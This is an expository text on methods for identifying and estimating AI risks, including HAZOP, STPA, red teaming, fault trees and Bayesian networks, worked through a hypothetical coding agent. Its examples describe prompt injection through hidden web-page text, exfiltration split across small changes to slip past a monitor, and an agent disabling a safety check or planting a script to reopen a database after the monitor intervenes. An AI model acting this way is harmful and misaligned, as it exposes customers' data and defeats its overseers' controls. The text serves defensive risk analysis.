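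Dozens of AI risk taxonomies exist, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines many of them. The researchers searched academic databases in April 2024, followed citations in both directions and consulted experts, which gave them 17,288 unique articles. Reviewers then screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and showed them likely matches first. They stopped after 7,945 articles, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. Of the 91 documents they read in full, 43 qualified. Later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74.

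The researchers extracted every category and subcategory of risk from these documents in the original wording, which gave them 1,725 entries. To sort the entries, they tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changed its categories to accommodate those that didn't fit, and repeated the process. They sorted the entries this way twice, because some documents classified risks by cause and others by type of harm.

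The resulting Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy groups risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

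These are the counts in the March 2026 paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives 65 documents, which matches the total before the last nine additions. The initiative's index lists no repository version later than December 2025.

Many of the documents describe the same dangers, so the figure of 1,725 overstates the number of separate ones. The repository leaves out how likely or severe each risk is and how risks interact. A single reviewer classified each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

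The repository is also of limited use for finding sources of risk, because the researchers excluded documents that focused on them and mainly collected things that could go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers sources more fully. It draws on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources, including unclear responsibility, the speed at which AI operates and practices whose effects accumulate. It does not assess whether what the literature describes is plausible, so an analyst has to do so.

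Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. For the coding agent, under "multi-agent risks", the analyst might ask what happens when a customer runs a second company's agent on the same repository and the two agents keep undoing each other's changes. The analyst might otherwise overlook "unfair discrimination", which is relevant because a customer could ask the agent to write software for screening job applicants.

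### What-if questions and HAZOP

Taxonomies contain general categories, so they give little detail about how a particular system might go wrong. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) focuses more closely on the system's design. A facilitator gathers people who know the system and uses prompts such as "timing" and "amount" to generate questions like "What if the same task arrives twice?" and "What if a repository is a hundred times larger than any the developer has tested?" For each question, the group notes possible sources of risk and the controls that already exist. A session takes little preparation and can include a customer or a support engineer. However, the answers depend on who is in the room. If nobody there knows how software packages reach the workspace, the group will struggle to answer a question about them.

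A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is stricter. The team divides the system into parts or flows and writes down what the designers intend each one to do. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords to the features of each part. Ziosi and colleagues mention "no", "more" and "less", and longer sets include "other than" and "late". Each combination suggests a deviation from the intent, and the team asks whether it could happen, what would cause it and what would follow. Writing down the intent is often useful in itself, because engineers may discover that they disagree about it.

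For the coding agent, take this intent: "The agent changes only the files that the programmer's task requires, and a person at the customer approves the change before it enters the main version." Three guidewords could produce the following rows (all entries are invented):

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | The agent changes 60 files for a task that needs three | A vague task, or a failing test in an unrelated part of the program | The reviewer skims the change and misses a serious flaw | Approval step, which is weaker for large changes |
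| Other than | The agent follows instructions that did not come from the programmer | Hidden text on a web page that the agent reads | The agent sends a customer's passwords to a stranger | Monitor, if it recognises the command as suspicious |
| Late | Approval comes five days after the agent tested the change | The only reviewer is on holiday | The main version has changed in the meantime, so the test results no longer apply | None |

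Results like the "late" row justify the effort. Delay sounds harmless, and people brainstorming about dangerous AI would probably never think of a reviewer's holiday. The developer could also fix the problem easily by having the agent rerun its tests after approval.

The analyst should add at least one organisational source to the register. Suppose the product team decides how suspicious a command must be before the monitor flags it, and also has a target for reducing customers' complaints about false alarms. The team has a motive to keep making the monitor less sensitive. None of the three rows covers this motive, because managers' targets are not part of the design. A HAZOP team could find it only by also writing down the intent of the developer's procedures.

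HAZOP also depends on a definite intent, which a pipe in a chemical plant and the approval step both have. A general-purpose model has thousands of intended uses, so it is nearly impossible to list every deviation that "other than" covers. Even when the intent is clear, HAZOP can miss harm from a system that works as its designers planned, because it looks for deviations. If a criminal customer asks for a program that steals bank details, an agent that delivers it on time has not deviated from the intent in the example.

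### FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every element of the system, works out how each could fail, and records the causes, effects and controls. The coding agent's monitor, for example, could stop running, miss a dangerous command or raise so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Going part by part makes it hard to overlook a mundane component and quickly shows which components have no backup.

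The method is less useful for the model itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a modern AI model this way. The analyst can list "the model produces a wrong answer" as a failure mode, but that one entry would cover most of what could go wrong.

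FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every part works. For example, no component has to break for the stranger to get in through an old password, an open internet connection and a web page with hidden instructions. Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques originally developed for hardware reliability, and FMEA is not among the ten they selected, although they cite earlier attempts to adapt FMEA and HAZOP to AI. Excluding FMEA makes sense for catastrophic risks from a model, but an afternoon of FMEA is still worthwhile for a product with a monitor, a workspace and an approval screen.

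### STPA and its trials on AI

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. It has four steps, which work as follows for the coding agent:

1. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, the system's boundary and its hazards. (In STPA, "hazard" means a dangerous state of the system.) Here the loss is a customer's data, and the hazard is code in the main version that nobody has reviewed.
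2. The analyst draws the control structure. Each controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The reviewer, for instance, approves or rejects the agent's changes and sees them on a screen.
3. The analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. A controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or too short a time.
4. For each unsafe action, the analyst works out why it could happen. Feedback may be missing, or the controller may have a wrong picture of the process.

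*From Silos to Systems (2024)* breaks an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the action, how acting or not acting is unsafe, the context, and the link to a hazard. In the agent's case, one unsafe control action would be that the reviewer approves a change the agent has modified since the reviewer read it, so unreviewed code enters the main version. This might happen because the screen does not show late modifications. The analyst can then derive a requirement that any modification cancels earlier approvals.

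Nothing broke in this case. The reviewer was careful, the agent may have been correcting a small mistake, and the screen worked as designed, so FMEA would probably have missed the problem. Since a controller can be a person, an algorithm or an organisation, the analyst can also draw the product team as a controller of the monitor and find the team's conflicting targets.

Researchers have applied STPA to AI in several publications. *From Silos to Systems* counts any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss, so STPA can cover discrimination as well as physical damage. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a threat model from AI control and identified causal factors that could lead to losses. AI control is a field that designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them. Mylius also discussed the method's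 cost to developers, its limitations and its possible benefits, such as better preparation for incidents. He recommended further work before anyone decides whether developers should adopt it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the four steps to loss of control. It singles out actions with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to handle, because humans and AI can work at very different speeds. If the coding agent runs 15 commands a minute and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond to an alert, the agent will have run 300 more commands before the engineer tells it to stop, so the instruction is correct but comes too late.

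*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through one hazard in detail, a mismatch between safeguards and what the model can do. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they don't, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A developer can meet these constraints only if it knows the model's actual capabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues note that tests establish only a lower bound on those capabilities, so the mismatch could go undetected.

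These trials show that analysts can apply STPA's steps to frontier AI and get specific requirements from them. They are weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Both Mylius and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* present their analyses as illustrations. A proper comparison would have separate teams apply different methods to the same system and then compare their findings. Koessler and Schuett credit STPA with a comprehensive view of the system, but gave it the mildest of their three ratings, under which companies are "encouraged" to use it.

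STPA can also miss sources of risk, because the analyst can find unsafe actions only for controllers that are in the diagram. If the diagram omits the outside company that supplies the agent's software packages, the analysis will not cover that company's mistakes.

### Open-ended red teaming

In *red teaming*, people attack the system itself, whereas the methods so far work from descriptions of it. The developer gives testers access and a broad goal, such as making the agent reveal a password, and lets them choose how to pursue it. Most model evaluations instead test for harms that someone has already specified. Red teaming is therefore one of the better ways to find out that a system does not behave as its designers described it.

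When an attack succeeds, the analyst still has to identify the source of risk behind it. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a licence file and find that the agent obeys it. If the developer only blocks instructions in licence files, the next attacker can use a different file. The analyst should record in the risk register that the agent treats text in a repository as if it came from the programmer, because this behaviour makes both attacks possible.

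Wisakanto and colleagues list several weaknesses of red teaming. Red teams look for failures they can demonstrate, so they may miss deeper problems. They usually can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and a failed attack does not prove that the next one would fail. They rarely cover the possible threats systematically, and more capable models may recognise a test and adapt to it.

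A two-week exercise also can't demonstrate some kinds of harm, such as programmers gradually losing the habit of reading code changes. Testing an agent can itself be dangerous if its workspace is less isolated than people think.

### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

Wisakanto and colleagues designed a method specifically for general-purpose AI. They begin with a taxonomy of four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (what the system knows about subjects such as cybersecurity or human psychology), affordances, and impact domains (the parts of life where harm occurs). Each category is divided into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the lowest contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards for their own system.

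The analyst then examines the aspects in three ways. *Bottleneck analysis* means raising one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holding the others fixed, and noting where new kinds of harm become possible. For example, if the coding agent's internet access is limited to reading a few approved documentation sites, an outsider can do little. Once it can read any page, strangers can give it instructions. Once it can also send data to any address, it can leak customers' secrets. The last two steps therefore deserve their own safeguards, even though the model's abilities never changed.

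*Competence-incompetence analysis* distinguishes harm caused by doing something unwanted well from harm caused by doing something wanted badly. The agent could write excellent malware for a criminal, or it could misread a task and delete a customer's orders. The two can also combine, as when an agent is skilled enough to disable a safety check that blocks its task but doesn't understand why the check was there. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from competence to be larger and harder to predict, because standard tests mostly measure errors. This analysis would identify the risk from the criminal customer, which HAZOP missed.

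*Aspect interaction analysis* checks whether pairs of aspects together enable or amplify harm. With *n* aspects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 aspects give 190 pairs, which a team could get through in a few days. They also give 1,140 groups of three, some of which matter a great deal. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access could together enable attacks that no two of them would. Because there are so many larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats for groups of three or more, instead of going through every combination.

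They accept that this approach gives up depth for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for identification, where missing a source does more harm than describing it roughly. But the top level of the taxonomy has no separate category for propensities or for the developer's organisation, so an analyst who followed only the headings could raise the monitor's quality to its plausible maximum without asking who has an interest in turning it down.

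### Do taxonomies create false confidence?

Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett, who rated taxonomies highly, also warned that they can give a misleading sense of completeness. A team that has filled in all 24 categories will feel that it has finished, and its managers will feel this even more strongly. But the AI Risk Repository adjusted its categories to fit risks from existing documents, so a risk that no document describes could not have led to a new category.

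The repository's figures seem to support the objection. Its frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting. If the coding agent's analyst had relied on one framework, it would most likely have contained nothing about two companies' agents working on the same code repository.

The usual reply is that people who search without a list overlook risks that others already know about. The same figures also support this reply. Specialists wrote many of the frameworks to describe the risks of AI, yet a typical framework still left out about two thirds of the risks found across the whole group. An analyst who brainstorms for an afternoon without a list is unlikely to do better. This evidence is imperfect because some of the frameworks deliberately covered only certain kinds of AI, such as language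 models. But it suggests that the danger comes mostly from relying on a single list, and that a merged list reduces that danger without removing it.

The order of work can reduce it further. If the team sees the taxonomy first, its categories will influence what people think of, so it is better to start with the open session, then go through a merged taxonomy to pick up known risks, and only then apply the slower methods to the parts of the system that matter most. For the coding agent, this would mean using HAZOP for the path from task to approved change, STPA for the approval step and the monitor, and red teaming as soon as there is a working version to attack.

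When a search of a category finds nothing, recording the effort spent, such as "two people, one hour", is more honest than just ticking the category off. The analyst should also note which method found each source. If the red team keeps finding sources that the written methods missed, the analyst has a reason to search longer. These notes also help the analyst later estimate how many sources no method found.

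## Tracing events and outcomes

A manager can't judge from a register of risk sources alone how bad the outcomes could be, so the analyst has to trace each source through events to the people it could harm. The coding agent's tendency to treat any text it reads as if it came from the programmer might waste ten minutes or expose the bank details of thousands of people, depending on what happens next.

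### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a *triplet*, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. They define the risk as the whole set of triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

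If the analyst leaves out the probabilities, the remaining pairs of scenario and damage describe only the hazard. An ocean is the same hazard for a rowing boat and a liner, but crossing it is much riskier in the rowing boat.

Each scenario in the set is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories should not overlap, or the analyst would count some events twice. Kaplan and Garrick add one category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, which makes the list logically complete but doesn't identify those scenarios.

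### From a source to a scenario

Before looking for what could go wrong, it helps to write down what should happen. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) calls this the "as-planned" scenario. Every risk scenario departs from the plan at an *initiating event* and runs until it reaches an *end state*. In the plan for the coding agent, it reads only the repositories the customer has chosen, works in its isolated workspace and submits a change, which a person then approves.

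According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that have to be in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a control may succeed or fail, and the final harm. It is also worth recording who suffers the harm and how long each step takes. The source about text that the agent mistakes for instructions could lead to this scenario (all details are invented):

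| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The agent treats text that it reads as if it came from the programmer |
| Conditions | Someone left a database password in the repository, and the workspace can connect to the customer's live database |
| Triggering event | While looking up an error message, the agent opens a web page with hidden text that tells it to inspect the database |
| Departure from authorised scope | The agent logs in to the live database, which nobody authorised it to open |
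| Controls that could stop it | A scan for passwords in the repository, limits on the workspace's connections, the developer's monitor |
| Consequences | The agent copies 40,000 client records to an outside address |
| People affected | The customer's clients, and the customer's staff who have to deal with the leak |
| Timing | Copying takes two minutes, the customer finds out after six weeks, and fraud against clients continues for a year |

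The timing entry shows which controls can act in time. For example, if a copy takes two minutes, an alert that an engineer reads the next morning can't stop it.

Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios tend to focus on a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. A scenario for the coding agent that ended with "the agent obeys hidden instructions" would also leave out part of that chain, so a reader could not tell who gets hurt or which controls might help.

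### Event trees

A single scenario follows one path, but the same event can end in several ways. In an *event tree*, the analyst starts from the event and works forward, branching wherever a control could work or fail. Suppose the agent has just logged in to the live database. The analyst could ask four questions:

1. Does the monitor close the session before the agent reads or changes any records? If so, nobody suffers harm, and the customer only has to change the password.
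2. If the session stays open, does any client data leave the customer's systems? If it does, the clients may become victims of fraud. They are third parties who never chose to use the agent.
3. If no data leaves, has the agent changed any records? If it has only read them, the customer spends a few days checking its logs.
4. If the agent has changed records, can the customer restore them from a backup? If so, its service is down for an afternoon. If not, it permanently loses some of its orders.

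The tree has five outcomes, ranging from no harm to fraud against outsiders. If the agent both leaks records and damages them, the analyst counts the incident once, as a leak, so the cost of that outcome has to include the repairs.

Event trees work well for systems that stay in the state a control leaves them in. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can generate new paths to failure that standard event diagrams do not capture. For example, after the monitor closes the session, the agent may still be trying to finish its task. It could add a script to its proposed change that opens the database once a reviewer approves the change. The branch labelled "no harm" would then lead to a leak three weeks later. The analyst should therefore ask, for every branch that ends safely, what the agent would try next.

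### Fault trees

A *fault tree* runs backward. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, an engineer starts with an undesired event and looks for the combinations of failures and outside events that could produce it. "And" gates join causes that must all be present, while "or" gates join alternatives. For the agent to log in to the live database, three things have to be true at once:

- It has a reason to try. The reason could be hidden text on a web page, a vague task, or a failing test that it could pass by altering live data.
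- It has a password. Either someone left one in the repository or the programmer pasted one into the task.
- It has a connection. Either the customer lets it work on live systems or someone made a mistake in the workspace's network settings.

Three possible reasons, two sources of passwords and two kinds of connection make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Engineers call these *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the event. Filtering hidden text out of web pages would eliminate four of the 12, and keeping live passwords away from the agent would eliminate all of them. The count doesn't show how often each combination occurs, however, and hidden text might account for most of the real cases.

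Fault trees have the same weakness as FMEA when applied to the model itself. The branch for the agent's reasons will stay incomplete, because nobody can list everything that might lead an agent to open a database. The other two branches cover ordinary passwords and network settings, which an engineer can list and check, so they are better places for the most important controls.

### Bow-tie diagrams

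Analysts can also start from a state partway through a scenario, as Kaplan describes, and draw both the tree of causes that leads into it and the tree of outcomes that leads out. A *bow-tie diagram* puts the causes and outcomes on either side of the event, which forms the knot, and adds the controls. According to bow-tie guidance from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, these diagrams became relatively popular in oil and gas, mining and aviation between the 1990s and the 2010s.

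*Using our bowtie risk analysis*, from Australia's civil aviation regulator (CASA), defines the bowtie's knot as the moment when people lose control of the hazard. For the coding agent, that moment is the login to the live database. The reasons, passwords and connections from the fault tree go on the left. Preventive controls, such as scanning repositories for passwords and blocking the workspace's access to live systems, go between them and the knot. The five outcomes go on the right, and between the knot and those outcomes are controls that limit the damage, such as closing the session, restoring a backup and warning clients.

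DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, written for Australian military aviation, recommends describing each consequence as a form of damage due to an event. "Data breach" would become "fraud losses for clients due to copied account details", which shows who is harmed.

A bow-tie can make a system look better protected than it is. The coding agent's monitor would appear on the left, where it flags suspicious commands before a login, and again on the right, where it closes the session. The diagram would show two barriers, but both fail if the monitor stops running. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues also notes that many controls for frontier AI are recent and that some have no sustained record in real use. It would be sensible to label each control as proven in use, tested only in a laboratory, or untested.

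### Why the most likely outcome is not enough

Suppose that 90% of the incidents in which the agent exceeds its scope cost $10,000, 9% cost $1 million and 1% cost $100 million (these figures are invented). The average, or mean, loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its share:

| Share of incidents | Loss per incident | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $9,000 | 0.8% |
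| 9% | $1 million | $90,000 | 8.2% |
| 1% | $100 million | $1,000,000 | 91.0% |
| 100% | | $1,099,000 | 100% |

The mean cost of an incident is about $1.1 million, and about 91% of that comes from the rarest branch. An analyst who reported only the most likely outcome would give the developer a figure of $10,000.

Experience may not correct the mistake. After 50 independent incidents, there is still about a 60% chance that none cost $100 million (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In that case, the average recorded loss would probably be around $100,000, one eleventh of the true mean, and a developer could sincerely believe that incidents are cheap.

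The mean also omits how much losses vary. Another product whose incidents always cost $1,099,000 would have the same mean. A company with $20 million in reserves could pay for any one of those incidents, but the coding agent's worst case would bankrupt it. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence and prefer a *risk curve*, which shows the probability of losing at least a given amount. For the coding agent, every incident costs at least $10,000, 10% cost at least $1 million and 1% cost $100 million.

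Planning only for the worst case does little to help a manager choose between designs, because almost any powerful tool has a dreadful worst case that is physically possible. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the worst-case scenario, which has the highest consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the *worst credible* scenario, which has the highest consequence that an analyst finds plausible. But what counts as credible depends on judgment, and someone who wants to launch a product may dismiss severe scenarios as implausible. The analyst should therefore explain why they ruled out anything worse than the scenario they chose.

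### Consequences that are easy to leave out

Lost orders and engineers' time can be measured in dollars, but Kaplan and Garrick allow the damage *x* to have several components, such as lives and property, which the analyst records separately. This helps with *intangible* consequences, such as the distress of a client whose medical history has leaked. Alongside the financial losses, the analyst can record how many people would be harmed and in what way, without having to price the distress or leave it out.

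*Delayed* consequences are easy to miss because an assessment tends to follow events only as far as the incident report does. Kaplan notes that damage can vary over time, so an estimate of damage needs to state the date it applies to. The leak in the scenario above might have cost nothing after one week, $50,000 after two months and $3 million after a year (these figures are also invented).

Some harms are *cumulative*, with no single event that counts as an incident. Suppose the agent adds an unnecessary software package in 5% of its 10,000 changes a month. Each package is harmless when a reviewer checks it. After a year, the customers' programs contain 6,000 more packages, and an attacker who corrupts any one of them may get in. An event tree that starts from a single change won't show this risk, so the analyst also needs to ask what would happen if the change were repeated a thousand times.

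*Irreversible* consequences affect which controls are useful. Two incidents might each cost $1 million, one in overtime to rebuild a database from a backup and the other in compensation for leaked home addresses. The database would then be as good as before, but the people whose addresses leaked would remain exposed because nobody can recall a copied address. Controls on the right-hand side of the bow-tie do little for such harm, so managing it depends mostly on preventing it.

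Other harms arise only when several systems interact. For example, the coding agent might change the name of a field in a supplier's price list, as its task requires. A retailer's purchasing agent might then fail to find the price, treat it as zero and order 50,000 units. The supplier's stock agent would mistake this order for a surge in demand and order more raw materials, which would push up prices for other buyers. All three agents would have stayed within their authorised scope, and an assessment of any one of them might have found nothing wrong.

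Wisakanto and colleagues note that interactions between AI systems can lead to behaviour that is difficult to predict from each system in isolation, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that most current tests examine isolated models. An analyst can start by drawing a tree for each system, then adding an arrow wherever an outcome for one system is an initiating event for another. If the arrows form a loop, as they would if higher prices led the supplier to request another change to the price list, the harm could grow with each round. The method works only for systems the analyst knows about, and a developer will rarely know which other agents read its customers' files.

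### What the Code asks of scenarios

In the European Commission's Code of Practice, identifying a systemic risk includes developing scenarios for it. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail for each systemic risk they have identified. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise.

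Like the Code's open-ended search for risks, the measure sets no minimum number, so a signatory could write one vague paragraph for each risk and call it appropriate. Measure 3.3 creates some pressure to do better, since it requires state-of-the-art risk modelling that builds on these scenarios, and it's hard to build a detailed model on a vague paragraph. Signatories must also describe the results of their modelling in the report they send to the AI Office.

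The Code also uses scenarios in a way that could weaken this pressure. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, the signatory doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk. It then doesn't have to give independent evaluators the access otherwise required after release. A developer that has written only a few, general scenarios will find it easier to conclude that the new model's scenarios aren't materially different. The other conditions limit this, since the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

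Touzet and colleagues list the parts of a well-formed scenario, and that list would be a reasonable test of what is appropriate. For the coding agent, a reader could check whether each systemic risk has at least one scenario that follows events until a person or organisation is harmed and names the controls that would have to fail.

### Harms with no precedent

Incident databases are a natural source of scenarios. ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk recommends using incident reports on similar systems, along with market data, usability studies and expert interviews. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Real incidents contain details that people in a meeting would be unlikely to invent, such as an alert sent to an employee who had left the company.

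But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, and people may be more likely to report the events that attract the most public attention than the most probable or most severe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that coding agents cause 900 private mishaps inside companies and 100 incidents that the public notices, and that people report 1% of the private mishaps and half of the public incidents. The database would then contain nine private mishaps and 50 public incidents, so the public ones would make up 85% of the entries but only 10% of what happened. Vivid entries can also distort the analyst's judgment, because people tend to think an event more probable if they can easily recall an example.

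Incident databases contain only events that have already happened. It is therefore reasonable to add a scenario because a similar incident has been recorded, but not to remove one because no similar incident has been. How much weight to give a particular report is a separate question, which depends on the quality of its evidence.

Scenario exercises can cover events without precedent. Participants extend current trends to describe the near future and construct imaginary but credible futures for the longer term. Ziosi and colleagues cite an exercise by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with scenarios ranging from the effects of gradual adoption to global catastrophe. These exercises help a developer consider consequences outside its own product, such as what happens to software firms if most of their customers use the same agent.

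The results of these exercises are highly uncertain, partly because developers often assess models early, while many harms emerge only after other companies have built the models into products. As in a SWIFT session, the choice of participants also biases the results. Security engineers, for example, will probably think of many intrusions and few labour disputes. Participants may also prefer a dramatic story with a clear cause to a slow decline, which is less interesting to present.

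Kaplan describes a technique that can produce more specific ideas. Participants ask, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" instead of asking what could go wrong. An engineer who tried this with the coding agent might propose hiding stolen data in the comments of 200 small changes, none of them suspicious enough for the monitor to flag. The developer could test whether this would work even if no incident database contained such a case. However, the technique is less likely to turn up accidents like the renamed field in the price list, because the question is about deliberate harm.

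### Detailed stories and their probability

People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the *conjunction effect*. In one of their experiments in the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension.

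This is a serious objection to risk scenarios, which are chains of such details. Suppose a scenario for the coding agent has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Every step sounds likely, so the whole story does too, but its probability is only about 33% (0.8⁵). With a 50% chance at each step, it falls to about 3%. A manager who has read a vivid page about hidden text and stolen records may spend the whole safety budget on threats from web pages and neglect the vague tasks that cause more of the trouble.

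Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to show which events depend on one another and where a control could break the chain. A story can do this even if nobody believes it will come true. The reply is convincing as long as the analyst doesn't treat the story as a forecast. Kaplan and Garrick's view of scenarios as categories helps because the analyst can use the detailed story to design controls, then assign a probability only to the broad category, such as "the agent opens a live system without authorisation", which includes every other way it could happen.

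Dependencies can also make a chain of events far more probable than it looks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent has a reason to open the live database in one change out of 100, and has a password and a connection equally often. If the three conditions were independent, they would coincide in one change out of a million, or about once in eight years at 10,000 changes a month. But a programmer in a hurry might write a vague task, paste in a live password and give the agent access to live systems, all for the same change. If half of the cases of each condition arose together like this, the three would coincide about 50 times a month.

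Touzet and colleagues found that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. In their example of phishing, an attacker who has failed 100 times will have learned from those failures, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

Working through the hurried programmer's story also helps analysts find a control they might miss if they only listed separate causes. The developer could have the agent reject any task that contains a live password, so that one person in a hurry could no longer create all three conditions at once.

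## Estimating risk and stating the uncertainty

A scenario shows how harm could occur. To decide whether to sell the coding agent more widely, the developer also needs to know roughly how often the harm would occur and how much damage it would do. Few people can estimate either directly, so the analyst splits the scenario into quantities that someone can measure or judge separately, then combines them.

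### From a scenario to a rate

Take the broad category in which the agent works outside its authorised scope and nothing stops it. The agent has to attempt something out of scope, access control has to let the attempt through, and monitoring has to miss it. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs a month, one for each change it submits. It makes an out-of-scope attempt in 1 of 1,000 runs, access control fails in 1 of 50 attempts, and monitoring fails in 1 of 5 (all figures for the agent in this section are invented). That gives

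120,000 runs a year × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 0.48 events a year,

or about one event every two years.

To turn this rate into a probability, the analyst needs a model of how events are spread over time. The usual choice is the *Poisson model*, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* events a year, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−*λ*). For *λ* = 0.48 that is 38%, made up of a 30% chance of exactly one event and an 8% chance of two or more.

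To account for severity, the analyst combines the rate with the spread of losses from the earlier example, in which an incident costs about $1.1 million on average and 1% of incidents cost $100 million. The expected loss is then about $530,000 a year. The analyst should separately report the chance of a $100 million loss, which is about one in 200 a year.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

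Suppose a test shows that the agent's underlying model can solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises. That percentage doesn't appear in the calculation above. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output, because a risk estimate has to be in units of likelihood and harm. Better hacking skills might raise the chance that an attempt gets past access control from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, which would multiply the rate of events by five. The analyst could learn little from those skills about how often the agent tries, or what is in the database when it succeeds.

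Somebody still has to judge how far a given score changes a given factor, which is the hardest part of the work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that, with a finished risk model, if an AI model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, we could be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A capability threshold in a frontier safety framework doesn't include an estimate of the harm, and without one nobody can work out how much the required safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

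Scores are easier to obtain and repeat than risk estimates, though, so a developer could reasonably use them to decide when a full estimate is due.

### When one fault defeats both controls

The rate of 0.48 events a year is calculated on the assumption that monitoring is no more likely to fail when access control has failed. If monitoring fails in 80% of those cases, the rate rises to 1.92 and the chance of at least one event in a year rises to 85%.

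This can happen even if each control looks fine when engineers test it alone. Suppose a faulty setup script connects the workspace to live systems and also stops it from sending its commands to the monitor. This fault is present in 1.5% of attempts, and access control fails for unrelated reasons in another 0.5%. When the monitor does receive the commands, it still misses one attempt in five. Both controls then fail in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 0.4% if their failures were independent. Engineers who tested only the monitor would find it failing about 21% of the time when they expected 20%, and would probably not be concerned.

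A *Bayesian network* represents such dependencies as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. For the agent, arrows would run from the setup fault to both access control and monitoring. The analyst can reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes. For instance, learning that access control failed during an attempt raises the probability that the setup fault is present from 1.5% to 75%.

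The network also helps compare repairs. Halving the monitor's ordinary failure rate would lower the number of events only from 1.92 to 1.86 a year, while preventing the setup fault would lower it to about 0.12.

### Scenario-based models and Bayesian networks

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two proposals for modelling frontier AI risk. In the scenario-based method of Murray and colleagues, analysts choose representative paths to harm and estimate how often each path begins, how likely it is to lead to harm and how much damage results. Jackson and several colleagues proposed the other method, in which analysts build a Bayesian network of the wider system, including defences, to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that would trigger a response such as a pause in deployment.

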